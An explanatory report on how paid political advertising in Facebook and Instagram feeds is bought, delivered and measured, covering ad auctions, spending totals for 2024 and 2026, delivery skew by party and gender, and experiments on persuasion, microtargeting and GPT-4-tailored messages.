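# Political advertising in social media feeds: how far a budget can shift opinion

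## What is paid placement in a social media feed?

Political advertising on social media means paying a platform such as Facebook, Instagram or X to show political messages to its users. Digital ads of every kind made up 2 to 3 percent of US political ad spending in 2016 and 18 percent, or $1.6 billion, in 2020, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute. The brief summarises an experiment that Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran before the 2020 election with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The effect of this spending on opinion is far less clear than its size. Experiments on real users and mathematical models of social networks can give very different answers, partly because of what an advertiser gets for its money.

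A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a user sees on opening the app. Most of it is organic content, which nobody paid to place and which appears because the user follows the account or the platform's ranking algorithm selected it. The platform also inserts sponsored content, which consists of posts or videos that someone paid to place. A sponsored post usually has the same frame and buttons as an organic one, plus a small label, so a user scrolling quickly can easily miss the difference.

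Paid placement adds a third party, the payer, to the relationship between user and platform. The payer may be a candidate, a party, an interest group, a company with a stake in some law, or a foreign state working through a front organization. Candidates are often not the biggest spenders. In US Senate races up to early August 2026, outside groups spent $620 million on ads in all media, while candidates spent $310 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026).

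These buyers also have different goals. The Brennan Center's *Online Ad Spending in 2024 Election Totaled at Least $1.9 Billion* (2025) sorted more than $250 million worth of Meta ads from the last two months of the 2024 campaign by purpose. Outside groups spent 90 percent of their money on persuading voters, and parties spent about three-quarters. Candidates spent 43 percent on persuasion and 42 percent on asking for donations. Total spending on political ads therefore overstates how much is spent on changing minds.

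### How an advertiser buys space

A campaign buying ads on Facebook first chooses an objective, such as getting clicks on a donation page or reaching as many people as possible. It then selects an audience by place, age or interests, or with its own data, such as a list of supporters or website visitors, and sets a budget and schedule. Meta's developer documentation, *Bidding*, describes the next settings: a bid strategy, a pacing system that controls spending over time, and a "billing event", which is what the advertiser pays for and can be a showing, a click or some other action.

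When a user opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta holds an instant auction among the ads that could fill the space, and it does so billions of times a day, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. Meta normally sets a campaign's bids automatically, as the advertising consultant Loomer (2025) explains, but an advertiser who wants more control can set a maximum or a target cost per result.

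The highest bid does not always win. *Your Guide to Facebook Bid Strategy*, an older Facebook handbook for advertisers, gives the rule by which the auction ranks ads:

total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + user value

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants. User value stands for the user's experience of the ad and depends on the ad's quality, what happens after a click, positive and negative reactions, and how often the ad has already appeared. The Keyword's more recent account has the same three ingredients.

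In this invented example, two campaigns want clicks from the same user. Ad A's bid is twice ad B's, but the platform predicts that the user is three times as likely to click on B. The last three columns are in dollars per thousand showings.

| | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Bid × rate | User value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | $2.00 | 1% | $20 | $15 | $35 |
| Ad B | $1.00 | 3% | $30 | $15 | $45 |

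Ad B wins with a bid half the size of ad A's. The campaign behind A would have to bid more than $3 per click to overtake it. A would also take the slot if users started hiding B and B's user value dropped from $15 to $2, which would lower B's total to $32.

Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a similar system for ads outside social feeds, which ranks them by bids, campaign goals and a quality score. Under such systems, a political message costs more to show to people who will probably ignore it than to people it suits. This is one reason an ad's actual viewers can differ from the audience the advertiser selected.

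A platform can predict clicks and donations because it observes them and can learn from past ones. It cannot observe a change of mind, so a campaign that wants to persuade has to order something else, such as ad showings or video views, and hope that opinion follows.

### What the money buys

Four quantities describe the result of a purchase. An impression is one showing of one ad to one user. Reach is the number of different people to whom the platform showed an ad at least once, and frequency is the average number of impressions per person reached. The cost per thousand impressions is what the advertiser pays for 1,000 showings. Two lines of arithmetic connect them:

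impressions = 1,000 × budget ÷ cost per thousand impressions

reach = impressions ÷ frequency

In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, ads cost an average of $25.10 per thousand impressions, so $100,000 would buy just under 4 million impressions. How many people that reaches depends on how often each person sees the ad. The campaign would reach about half a million people if each saw it eight times, but only about 100,000 if each saw it forty times. Advertisers have some control over this balance, because Meta also sells campaigns with a predicted reach and a controlled frequency.

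A campaign also shares the feed with other political advertisers. According to the Cato Institute brief, the average Facebook participant in the experiment saw 132 impressions of 72 different political ads in the six weeks before the 2020 election, or fewer than two impressions per ad. At the average price, all political advertisers spent roughly $3.30 on that person's Facebook feed in that period, including spending by opposing sides.

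### Payments that do not look like ads

Besides buying a standard ad, an account can pay to boost an organic post it has already published. The platform then shows the post, often with its existing likes and comments, to people who do not follow the account. Boosting is still an ad purchase and goes through the same auction. It is mainly more convenient, because the buyer presses a button on an existing post and makes fewer choices.

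In a paid influencer post, a campaign or group pays the creator, not the platform, to publish a message. The ranking algorithm then distributes it much as it would any other post by that person. The Brennan Center found that fees range from a few thousand dollars per post to $100,000 for creators with millions of followers. At the 2020 price, $100,000 spent on ordinary ads would buy 4 million impressions. The top fee is worth paying only if the post gets more impressions than that or if followers trust the creator more than they would trust an ad.

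The Democratic National Committee and Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign paid more than $4 million to firms that specialise in influencers. Nobody knows the total for the whole election, because US rules don't require the payer, the creator or the platform to publish such payments. This lack of disclosure also helps covert buyers. In September 2024 the US Department of Justice alleged in an indictment that Russian operatives had channelled $10 million to Tenet Media, a company that promoted right-wing content through a network of influencers.

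Paid account verification is the least typical form of paid placement. The account holder pays for a subscription and receives a badge and, on some platforms, better placement. X, for example, has sold subscriptions that rank the subscriber's replies higher. The fee doesn't buy a set number of impressions or a choice of audience, but it gives the subscriber an ongoing ranking advantage for posts that carry no "sponsored" label. Some network models represent this kind of advantage as a group of priority users whose posts the platform favours.

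### How much money is involved

Political advertisers spent more than $12 billion in the two-year cycle leading up to the US midterms of November 2026, the elections for Congress and many governorships halfway through a president's term. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) takes this total from the final data of the tracking firm AdImpact. It was a record for a US election cycle, 8 percent more than in the 2024 presidential cycle and about three times the total for the 2018 midterms. AdImpact does not adjust for inflation, so the real increase on 2024 is smaller. The firm tracks the vast majority of spending but not all of it, according to Axios' *2026 midterm elections projected to set new advertising record* (2025).

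Most of this money never went near a social media feed. Broadcast and cable television took about 61 percent of it up to 28 October, down from nearly 72 percent in the 2022 cycle, as Katz (2026), in *Political Ad Spending Nears $12 Billion*, reported. Streaming more than doubled its take and passed cable to become the second-largest destination. The Wesleyan Media Project published a finer breakdown, for House, Senate and governors' races only and up to 9 August:

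| Medium | Spending ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television | 1,357 | 45.5% |
| Streaming and connected television | 781 | 26.2% |
| Digital platforms (Meta, Google, Snapchat, X) | 425 | 14.2% |
| Local cable | 347 | 11.6% |
| Other, such as radio and satellite | 76 | 2.5% |

Even the 14 percent digital share covers more than feed ads, because Google's part includes search ads and ads on outside websites. It also excludes ads in the YouTube app on television sets, which count as streaming. The Brennan Center and its partners added up $1.9 billion from the platforms' own reports for 2024. Meta took more than $1 billion of that, Google $846 million, Snap $27 million and X $24 million, so Meta, Snap and X together had about 55 percent. If the 14 percent share and this split both held for the whole 2026 cycle, feeds on those three platforms took around $1 billion of the $12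 billion.

That estimate is rough and may well be too high. More than half of the spending in the races tracked by the Wesleyan Media Project came after 9 August; the total had passed $7 billion by late October, according to its *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Digital platforms tend to get their largest share of spending early, when candidates are raising money. In 2025, a year with few elections, they had 24 percent of spending, according to AdImpact. Reflecting this use in fundraising, Senate candidates had put 26 percent of their ad money into digital platforms by August 2026, compared with less than 11 percent for outside groups in the same races. Missing data could also make the estimate too low, since none of these totals include influencer fees and some platforms publish no usable figures.

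### From budget to votes

A campaign's budget buys impressions, which reach a certain number of people. Some of those people may change their opinion, and some of those changes may alter a vote. Researchers measure the change in opinion as a persuasion effect, which is the difference in average opinion between people randomly assigned to see a message and people who were not. They often measure the effect on votes in net votes, which are the votes gained by the advertised side minus the votes gained by its opponent.

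The $100,000 campaign bought 4 million impressions and reached half a million people. Suppose that one in a thousand of them votes for the advertised candidate but would otherwise have stayed at home. The campaign has then gained about 500 votes at $200 each, or 5 per $1,000. This is close to the 6 votes per $1,000 that the Cato Institute brief cites from earlier research on television. For Facebook and Instagram ads in 2020, Allcott and colleagues put the return at no more than 30 net votes per $1,000. Their figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate, since the experiment detected no significant effect on turnout and no consistent effect on candidate choice.

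Because the steps multiply, a weak step reduces the total effect however strong the others are. Doubling the budget does nothing if the message persuades nobody, and a persuasive message gains few votes if the platform shows it mainly to people who already agree. This calculation leaves out spillover, the effect an ad may have on people who did not see it but talk to people who did. An experiment that compares users who saw the ads with users who did not can miss spillover, while in a network model it can account for most of the result.

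## Who sees the ads that a budget buys?

Dividing a budget by a price gives an average number of impressions per person, but hardly anyone sees exactly that many ads. Platforms seldom let outsiders find out who saw which ads. Meta made an exception for the 2020 experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, who used its internal records of the participants. The results were published in March 2026 in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. Meta removed political ads from some participants' feeds, but the exposure figures come from the control group, whose feeds it did not change.

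The table shows political ad impressions per user per week in the six weeks before the election. The researchers weighted the participants to resemble each platform's US users.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23 | 6.2 |
| Median | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| 99th percentile | 175 | 71 |
| Users averaging at least one a week | 79% | 57% |

Facebook users saw a mean of 23 political ad impressions a week but a median of 9.1, so a heavily exposed minority accounts for most of the total. The half of users who saw 9.1 or fewer received at most a fifth of all impressions (0.5 × 9.1 ÷ 23). The top 1 percent saw at least 175 each and received at least 7.6 percent. People in swing states and people who had voted in 2016 saw more political ads than others.

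Allcott and colleagues cite earlier research in which the average American saw 8.4 political ads a week on television before the elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. That figure can't be compared directly with a count of feed impressions, because an impression is counted as soon as the ad appears, even if the user scrolls straight past it.

### Mostly the party's own supporters

The researchers used two classifications to work out whom these ads favoured. The narrower one, from OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in US politics, counts an ad as presidential only if its sponsor has financial ties to a presidential campaign. It covers 20 percent of the political impressions on Facebook. The broader one, from the Wesleyan Media Project, is based on the ad's text and covers 61 percent.

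Under the broader definition, 92 percent of the presidential ad impressions that Democrats saw favoured Joe Biden, and 66 percent of those that Republicans saw favoured Donald Trump. The Republican figure is lower partly because two-thirds of all partisan presidential impressions were Democratic. Under the narrower definition, the figures are 93 percent for Democrats and 83 percent for Republicans. Strong partisans saw the most ads for their side, and independents saw the fewest political ads of any kind. People who said they were undecided also saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds.

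How campaigns chose their audiences helps to explain this. About 62 percent of political impressions on Facebook, and 71 percent on Instagram, came from list-targeted ads, which advertisers aim using their own data. On Facebook, 54 percent of political impressions came from ads that used an uploaded list of people, 25 percent from ads that used visitors to the advertiser's website, and 20 percent from ads that used "lookalikes", users whom Facebook's software judges similar to a group the advertiser already has. These shares overlap because one ad can use several methods. For presidential ads, the list-targeted share was 73 percent under the broad definition and 90 percent under the narrow one. Allcott and colleagues think the heavy use of lists may mean that campaigns deliberately targeted their own supporters, although a campaign could also upload a list of swing voters.

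Campaigns had a good reason to show ads to their own supporters, since supporters give money. Of the presidential impressions, 46 percent asked for donations, 26 percent tried to persuade, 17 percent collected contact details and 5.5 percent sold merchandise. Persuasion was the most common goal only among ads that reached the other party's supporters. Multiplying the averages (23 × 0.61 × 0.26) gives fewer than four persuasive presidential impressions a week for the average Facebook user, and the median user probably saw fewer. A machine-learning model assigned these goals from the ads' text, and a request for money may also persuade some people.

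### What $100,000 buys at this level of exposure

The researchers calculated an average price of $25.10 per thousand impressions for presidential ads, using the midpoints of the cost ranges in Meta's public archive. At that price, $100,000 buys about 3.98 million impressions.

Over the six weeks, the average Facebook participant with a party leaning saw 55 more presidential ads for their own side than for the other. A campaign would pay $1.38 to show one person 55 ads, so its $100,000 would cover about 72,000 people. Covering five million Facebook users in a large state would cost $6.9 million.

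The figure of 55 depends on the definition of a presidential ad. Under the narrow definition it falls to 22, and the same budget would reach about 181,000 people. The figure also combines 74 for Democrats with 27 for Republicans, and it doesn't show how uneven exposure is within each group. If the campaign's impressions were spread as unevenly as political ads in general, the campaign would spend at most $20,000 of its budget on the less exposed half of its 72,000 people and at least $80,000 on the other half.

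### How ad delivery changes the audience and the price

In ad delivery, the platform automatically chooses which people in the selected audience see an ad. The auction favours ads that the user is likely to respond to, so a Trump ad that the platform expects Democrats to ignore needs a higher bid to appear in their feeds. The platform then spends more of a fixed budget on showing the ad to Republicans, even if the campaign selected both groups.

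Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, tested who sees political ads by registering as a political advertiser and spending about $13,700 on Facebook ads. They ran an ad from Trump's campaign, an ad from Bernie Sanders's campaign for the Democratic nomination, and a neutral ad that encouraged people to vote. All three ran from the same account at the same time, with the same budget and the same lists of registered voters in North Carolina. Facebook doesn't report viewers' party, so the researchers built the lists to let a viewer's region stand in for it. The audience was about 69 percent Democratic for the Sanders ad, 47 percent for the neutral ad and about 39 percent for the Trump ad.

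Early clicks could produce such a gap, because the platform learns from them. To check, the researchers ran ads that looked identical to users but whose links sent Facebook's software to Trump's campaign page, Sanders's page or a neutral one. The audiences still differed, so Facebook must have sorted the ads at least partly by their content, before any user had responded.

Reaching the other side also cost more. Among conservatives, the Sanders ad cost $15.39 per thousand impressions, 40 percent more than the Trump ad at $10.98. The neutral ad cost $12.65. At the 2020 price, $100,000 would buy 55 impressions each for 72,000 supporters, or for about 52,000 opponents if the same premium applied.

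The premium was larger when the researchers tried to reach everyone in an audience. In a seven-day test, they allowed only one impression per user, which forced Facebook to keep finding new people. By the end, the Sanders ad had cost $21 per thousand liberals reached and the Trump ad more than $40. Each further thousand people also cost more than the last. For the Sanders ad, the first thousand liberals cost about $5 and the first thousand conservatives about $10. Once the ad had reached 10,000 of each, the next thousand cost about $15 for liberals and $37 for conservatives.

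These were a handful of ads with budgets of $20 to $100 a day, and a national campaign may face a smaller penalty. The skew was weaker in larger audiences and disappeared for lists of political donors. The researchers speculate that Facebook knew too little about those donors to predict their responses.

### Do some parties pay more than others?

Real campaigns are harder to compare because their ads differ in many ways at once. In *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising*, Papakyriakopoulos, Tessono and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 800,000 ads from the 2020 US election and compared their reported costs with the platforms' own estimates for similar ads. Facebook and Google appeared to charge campaigns different rates for the same regions and demographic groups, but the public data were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

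*Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) uses better data, from the German federal election of 2021, because Meta had by then begun giving approved researchers the targeting settings of political ads. Across 81,549 ads, one euro bought an average of 203 impressions for the far-right AfD and 36 for the Greens. The AfD also reached 13 percent more men than it targeted, while the Greens reached more women than they targeted.

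Much of this wide gap may have causes other than favouritism. The parties ran different ads for different audiences, and Green voters have above-average incomes, which may make them expensive to reach. The researchers therefore predicted each ad's impressions per euro from its targeting, content, timing and sponsor. The AfD got only about 2 percent more impressions per euro than predicted. That figure may be too low, because the sponsor was one of the predictors, so the prediction already included part of any advantage the AfD had.

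When different parties' accounts run identical ads, the content of the ads can't explain differences in price. For *The Cost of Reach*, researchers placed 135 identical ads through the accounts of three Dutch parties before the 2022 municipal elections, and one party paid 9 to 11 percent less per thousand users. Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues ran a larger audit with 30 parties in eight countries before the 2024 European elections (*United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms?*). Prices for the same appeal to vote differed by up to 27 percent between parties in the same country, but by only 4 percent on average.

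These gaps are much smaller than those that Ali and colleagues found, perhaps because the studies varied different things. Ali and colleagues tested different messages from the same account, whereas Votta and colleagues changed the account and kept the message the same. An ad's content and the platform's prediction of who will like it seem to affect its price more than who pays for it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in year, country and audience.

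Location affects price more than either factor. In the European audit, prices differed by up to 332 percent between countries, with Denmark and Hungary at the extremes, so the American figure of $25.10 may not apply elsewhere. In both audits, people aged 18 to 24 tended to cost more to reach than older people.

### Party audiences in Switzerland and the EU

People can see far fewer political ads outside an American presidential race, as in Switzerland. Capozzi (2025), in *The Direct Democracy Paradox*, collected political ads that ran on Facebook and Instagram there between January 2021 and September 2025. The ads generated about 560 million impressions and cost over 4.5 million Swiss francs, or roughly 8 francs per thousand impressions. Switzerland has 5.6 million eligible voters, so this averages about 100 impressions per voter over almost five years, or one every two and a half weeks.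 The average US Facebook user saw 23 political ads a week at the height of the 2020 campaign.

Predictably, ads from the right-wing Swiss People's Party reached an older and more male audience than all other parties' ads combined, while ads from the Greens reached a younger and more female one. Capozzi calls this microtargeting, in which parties show different messages to narrow groups based on their personal characteristics. But he also says the data can't separate the effects of campaign managers' choices from those of Meta's delivery system, so Meta's system may account for some of the pattern.

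He also found that voters approved referendum proposals more often when the Yes side had a larger share of the ad impressions. The moderate correlation (0.39) is weak evidence that ads changed the results, because a popular proposal can attract both money and votes.

Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, tried to isolate Meta's part in deciding who sees political ads. From a set of more than 110,000 ads from the 2024 European elections, they examined those that the parties had not aimed at either sex. The "excess male share", which is the male share of an ad's viewers minus the female share, was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties than for other parties, after adjustment for content, timing, country and age targeting. That is about 3 more men in every 100 viewers, since a shift from 50–50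 to 53–47 raises the excess by 6 points. Compared with centrist parties, the excess was 7.0 points higher for the far right and 7.4 points lower for the far left.

The effect is modest, and Meta's delivery system may not be responsible for all of it. The researchers had no data on targeting by interests or behaviour. A party that aimed its ads at people interested in hunting, say, would get a largely male audience without selecting men.

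### Newer delivery systems

Meta has since handed more of the process to AI. *GRACE* (2026), a paper on faster ad selection, explains that software in a conventional ad system first discards the ads whose targeting rules exclude the user, then retrieves a much smaller set of candidates for ranking. Jensen (2026) reports in *Who decides which political ads you see online?* that Meta's retrieval system, Andromeda, narrows tens of millions of ads and variations to a few thousand. An ad that Andromeda drops is never ranked for that user. GRACE merges the early stages by using a generative model that directly outputs the identifiers of suitable ads and must apply the advertiser's audience rules as it does so.

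Another set of Meta tools, Advantage+, can choose audiences, budgets and placements for the advertiser. This makes it harder to distinguish what a party asked for from what the platform chose. The trade site PPC Land reports a common complaint that ads optimized for clicks tend to reach older users, who click more, regardless of the audience the advertiser wanted.

It can be hard to tell whether an advertiser chose an ad's audience, as New Zealand's 2026 campaign shows. The broadcaster RNZ found that only men had seen 92 of the more than 500 ads that the National Party ran on Facebook and Instagram that year. Only women had seen one other ad, which the party says it didn't place. The Greens had 13 ads that only women saw and none that only men saw. Jensen warns that such figures don't prove deliberate targeting, because Meta's software now makes many of the choices. But in the European data,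 delivery shifted audiences by only a few points, so an audience with no women looks more like the result of a setting the advertiser chose. Even before the software made so many of these choices, about 15 percent of political ads on Facebook in the US in 2020 had an audience that was almost entirely male or almost entirely female.

Jensen points out that existing studies of political ads can't establish what Meta's current systems do. Meta introduced a related system to reduce skew after a settlement with the US Department of Justice in 2022. It automatically changes bids to bring an ad's audience closer to the mix of people who were eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) audited this system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, but only for housing, job and credit ads. They ran the same ads with and without the system. The skew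 fell, but the advertiser paid more for each person reached.

Imana and colleagues got better results by splitting the budget between groups. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives the example of an advertiser who replaces one campaign with two separately funded ones, for people under and over 65. A party could reserve part of its budget for opponents in the same way. It would probably still pay more to reach each opponent, since Ali and colleagues found that the price gap remained even when each audience had its own budget.

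Uneven delivery also complicates a campaign's own tests. If one of two ads gets more clicks, its message may be better, or the platform may have shown it to a more receptive audience. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) addresses this problem.

### What ad libraries cannot show

Most of the studies above rely on ad libraries, the public archives in which platforms list political ads with their sponsors, approximate costs and audiences. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues noted that in 2020 Facebook's library showed who had seen an ad but not whom the advertiser had targeted, while Google's showed the reverse. Meta now publishes both, but separately. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate advertising, explains that the Ad Library describes the audience an ad reached, while the Ad Targeting Dataset describes the audience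 the advertiser sought.

Even together, these records don't fully explain ad delivery. They leave out the competing bids and the platform's predictions about each user. In the German data, the targeting settings and other ad characteristics accounted for only 40 percent of the variation in impressions per euro.

A more basic gap is that the library can't link one ad's viewers to another's, so it doesn't show how many ads each person saw. It reports on each ad separately and breaks down the viewers by age, sex and region, but not by party or by whether they had already decided how to vote. The 110,000 ads from the European elections had about 5 billion unique views, counting each person once per ad. That averages roughly 13 different ads for each of some 373 million eligible voters, but the total would be the same if a quarter of them had seen more than 50 ads and the rest none. Distinguishing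 these cases requires records of which ads each user saw, and for the US figures only Meta could supply them.

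## How much does one ad change opinion, and does tailoring it help?

Comparing people who saw a candidate's ad with people who didn't does not show whether the ad changed anyone's mind. Campaigns show most of their ads to their own supporters, so the people who saw the ad would like the candidate better even if it had no effect. A survey experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who watches the ad.

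Researchers recruit people online and randomly assign each to watch either a political ad or a placebo video on an unrelated topic, such as texting while driving. Immediately afterwards, everyone answers the same questions about the candidate or policy. The two groups differ only by chance and by what they watched, so the gap between their average answers estimates the ad's persuasion effect. Both groups watch a video because, if only one did, impatient people might drop out of that group alone and distort the comparison.

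### What 617 campaign ads achieved

Campaigns run many such experiments and rarely publish them. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses the archive of one testing company, Swayable. The archive holds 146 experiments that 51 campaigns commissioned around the 2018 and 2020 US elections, with 617 video ads and about 500,000 respondents. It includes disappointing results, which campaigns and researchers tend to leave unpublished. All the ads supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. Four of the paper's eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the academics among them analysed the data independently.

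Respondents rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and how favourably they saw the candidate, from 0 to 10. The researchers converted both scales to 100 points. "Downballot" races are those for offices below the presidency. The spread is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects.

| Elections | Vote choice: average effect | Vote choice: spread | Favourability: average effect | Favourability: spread |
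|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.42 | 0.85 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The article's text gave the 2018 spread for vote choice as 1.5 points. In 2026, *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrected this to 1.4 and fixed five other minor errors, none of which affects a conclusion.

The results were similar when the researchers counted each respondent as either for or against the candidate. So the average presidential ad won over roughly one viewer in 120, and the average ad in a 2020 downballot race won over about one in 85.

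The typical ad had only a few hundred viewers, so luck alone would make some ads look better than others. The researchers estimated how much variation luck would produce and attributed the rest to real differences between ads. Averaged over the elections, the remaining variation had a standard deviation about half the average effect (a ratio of 0.51). An ad one standard deviation above average therefore persuades about three times as many people as an ad one standard deviation below it (1.5 against 0.5 times the average effect).

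Effective ads are very hard to identify by looking at them. Student assistants coded each ad's tone, messenger, emotional appeal, use of facts and other features, and the researchers checked whether any feature predicted a larger effect. In 39 comparisons across elections, only "pushiness" had a consistent, statistically significant effect. Pushier ads did more for a candidate's favourability in both sets of 2020 races, though not for vote choice. The students agreed only weakly on which ads were pushy.

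Professionals also seem to be poor at predicting which messages will persuade. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* quotes a study by Broockman, Kalla and colleagues in which practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance. Grow Progress sells message tests, so it has a motive to publicise this result, but the result fits the Swayable data. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford suggests that one reason is that campaign staff, who tend to be young, progressive and highly political, mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters.

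### Why testing favours campaigns with more money

If nobody can tell which ad is best by looking at them, a campaign has to test its ads. A test costs the same however large the campaign is, but its benefit grows with the amount the campaign then spends showing the winning ad. Hewitt and colleagues argue that testing therefore increases the influence of money in elections.

An invented example with their prices shows how. An ad costs $15,000 to make, a test costs $2.50 per respondent, and an average ad gains one net vote per $200 of airtime, a figure from research on television. Two campaigns each spend $125,000 to make five ads and test them on 20,000 people. Each then runs an ad that is 50 percent more effective than average.

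| | $1 million budget | $5 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| Votes gained without testing | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Money left after the test | $875,000 | $4,875,000 |
| Votes gained with the tested ad | 6,563 | 36,563 |
| Gain from testing | 1,563 | 11,563 |

The richer campaign has five times the money but gets more than seven times the benefit.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated the same choice in more detail, varying the number of ads and respondents and allowing for tests that pick the wrong ad by chance. At the spread they had measured, campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million did best when they spent 10 to 13 percent of the money on testing. Testing gained 1,581 extra votes for a $1 million campaign and 15,197 for a $5 million one, which could afford more ads and larger tests. In total, the larger campaign gained about six times as many votes with five times the budget.

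These numbers depend heavily on the figure of $200 per vote. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues found no consistent effect on candidate choice, which may suggest that ads in a feed gain almost no votes on average. If so, an ad 50 percent better than average also gains almost none. The calculation also leaves out the opponent, who can buy the same tests. Testing is already common, at least among Democrats. Swayable alone tested ads in 20 of the 36 closest House races of 2022, compared with 6 of 30 in 2018.

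### Why the effect shrinks in a feed

At Facebook's 2020 price, $200 buys about 8,000 impressions. If it takes that many to gain one vote, seeing an ad in a feed has about a hundredth of the effect of seeing it in a survey, since ads shown in surveys won over one person in 85 in the 2020 downballot tests. Hewitt and colleagues use almost the same conversion in their appendix, where, as corrected by the errata, an effect of 1.51 points in a survey corresponds to 0.015 points in the field.

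Attention probably explains much of this gap. Survey respondents agreed to watch a video, and the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check, whereas people using a feed can scroll past an ad. Respondents also answer within minutes, before the effect can fade or an opposing ad can counter it. Some may guess the survey's purpose and give the answer they think the researchers want.

An experiment with chatbots shows how much difference forcing people to engage with a message can make. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks,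 then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

That one conversation shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. A small part of the difference arises because 40 percent of the people given the quietly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. On the study's more precise three-question scale, the effects were 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations. Even if the smaller effect came entirely from the other 60 percent, it would average 0.057 among them, about a sixth of the larger one. A passing remark seems to do far less than a conversation devoted to the subject. An ad in a feed is more like a passing remark, although the ratio for ads could be quite different.

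A campaign choosing between two ads may not need to worry that survey effects are too large, as long as the ad that does better in the survey also does better in the feed. Hewitt and colleagues assume that all effects shrink by the same proportion. They know of no test of this assumption, which would take a field experiment with many different ads. The assumption could easily be wrong, because an ad that builds slowly to a strong ending may do well among people who have to watch all of it and badly among people who can leave after a second. Hewitt and colleagues did find that policy ads that performed better in one survey tended to perform better again six months later. This is some evidence that the rankings are stable over time, but because both tests were surveys, it doesn't show whether the rankings hold in the feed.

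### Matching the ad to the viewer

Microtargeting, which shows different ads to different people, can do better than showing everyone the best single ad only if people differ in which ad works best on them. Suppose half of an audience are Democrats and half are Republicans. Ad A moves Democrats by 4 points and Republicans by 0, while ad B moves Democrats by 1 and Republicans by 3. Either ad, shown to everyone, moves the audience by an average of 2 points. Showing A to the Democrats and B to the Republicans moves it by 3.5, a gain of 75 percent. If A were the better ad for both groups, matching would gain nothing over showing everyone A.

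Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found a gain of about this size in a 2022 experiment, described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads or read only basic information about a policy. The policies were universal basic income and the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill. A machine-learning model used their answers to predict which ad would work best on each kind of person. In the second phase, more than 5,000 participants saw a random ad, the best single ad from the first phase, or an ad the model picked for them based on one to four personal characteristics. A control group again saw only the basic information.

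Matching ads to people by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. Matching by several characteristics did no better, probably because each extra characteristic divides the test data into smaller groups and leaves the model with less evidence about each. David Rand, one of the researchers, says campaigns face a related problem outside the laboratory because they seldom find out whose minds they changed.

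The 70 percent figure is a favourable case. The advantage differed a lot between the two policies. Velez and colleagues note that even random ads moved opinion on basic income, while opinion on immigration shifted clearly only with microtargeting. The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign. The method also needs a large test, but 23,000 respondents at $2.50 each would cost $57,500, which a well-funded campaign can easily afford.

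### Letting a language model do the tailoring

Language models could make tailoring easier, since they can write a new message for each person without any test. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tried this with GPT-4, then the most powerful public model. Participants gave details such as their age and party, and GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some people read a message tailored to up to nine of their own attributes, some read one tailored to the wrong attributes, and some read a generic message. The table shows the shift in opinion in percentage points, compared with people who read no persuasive message.

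| Issue | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

Tailoring gave no overall advantage. The average difference between tailored and generic messages could be due to chance, and on China and NATO the generic message was clearly better. Messages tailored to nine attributes did no better than messages tailored to one. The results for renewable energy mean little, because support was already so high that no message could raise it much.

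Hackenburg and Margetts tailored their messages differently from Tappin and colleagues, which may explain why the two sets of results look inconsistent. Tappin's team chose among finished ads based on how similar people had reacted to them. Hackenburg and Margetts used GPT-4 to predict what, say, a religious Democrat in her fifties would find convincing, and they suggest that its output may have relied on stereotypes. Campaign professionals are poor at predicting what persuades, so it isn't surprising that messages based on a language model's predictions did no better than a good generic argument.

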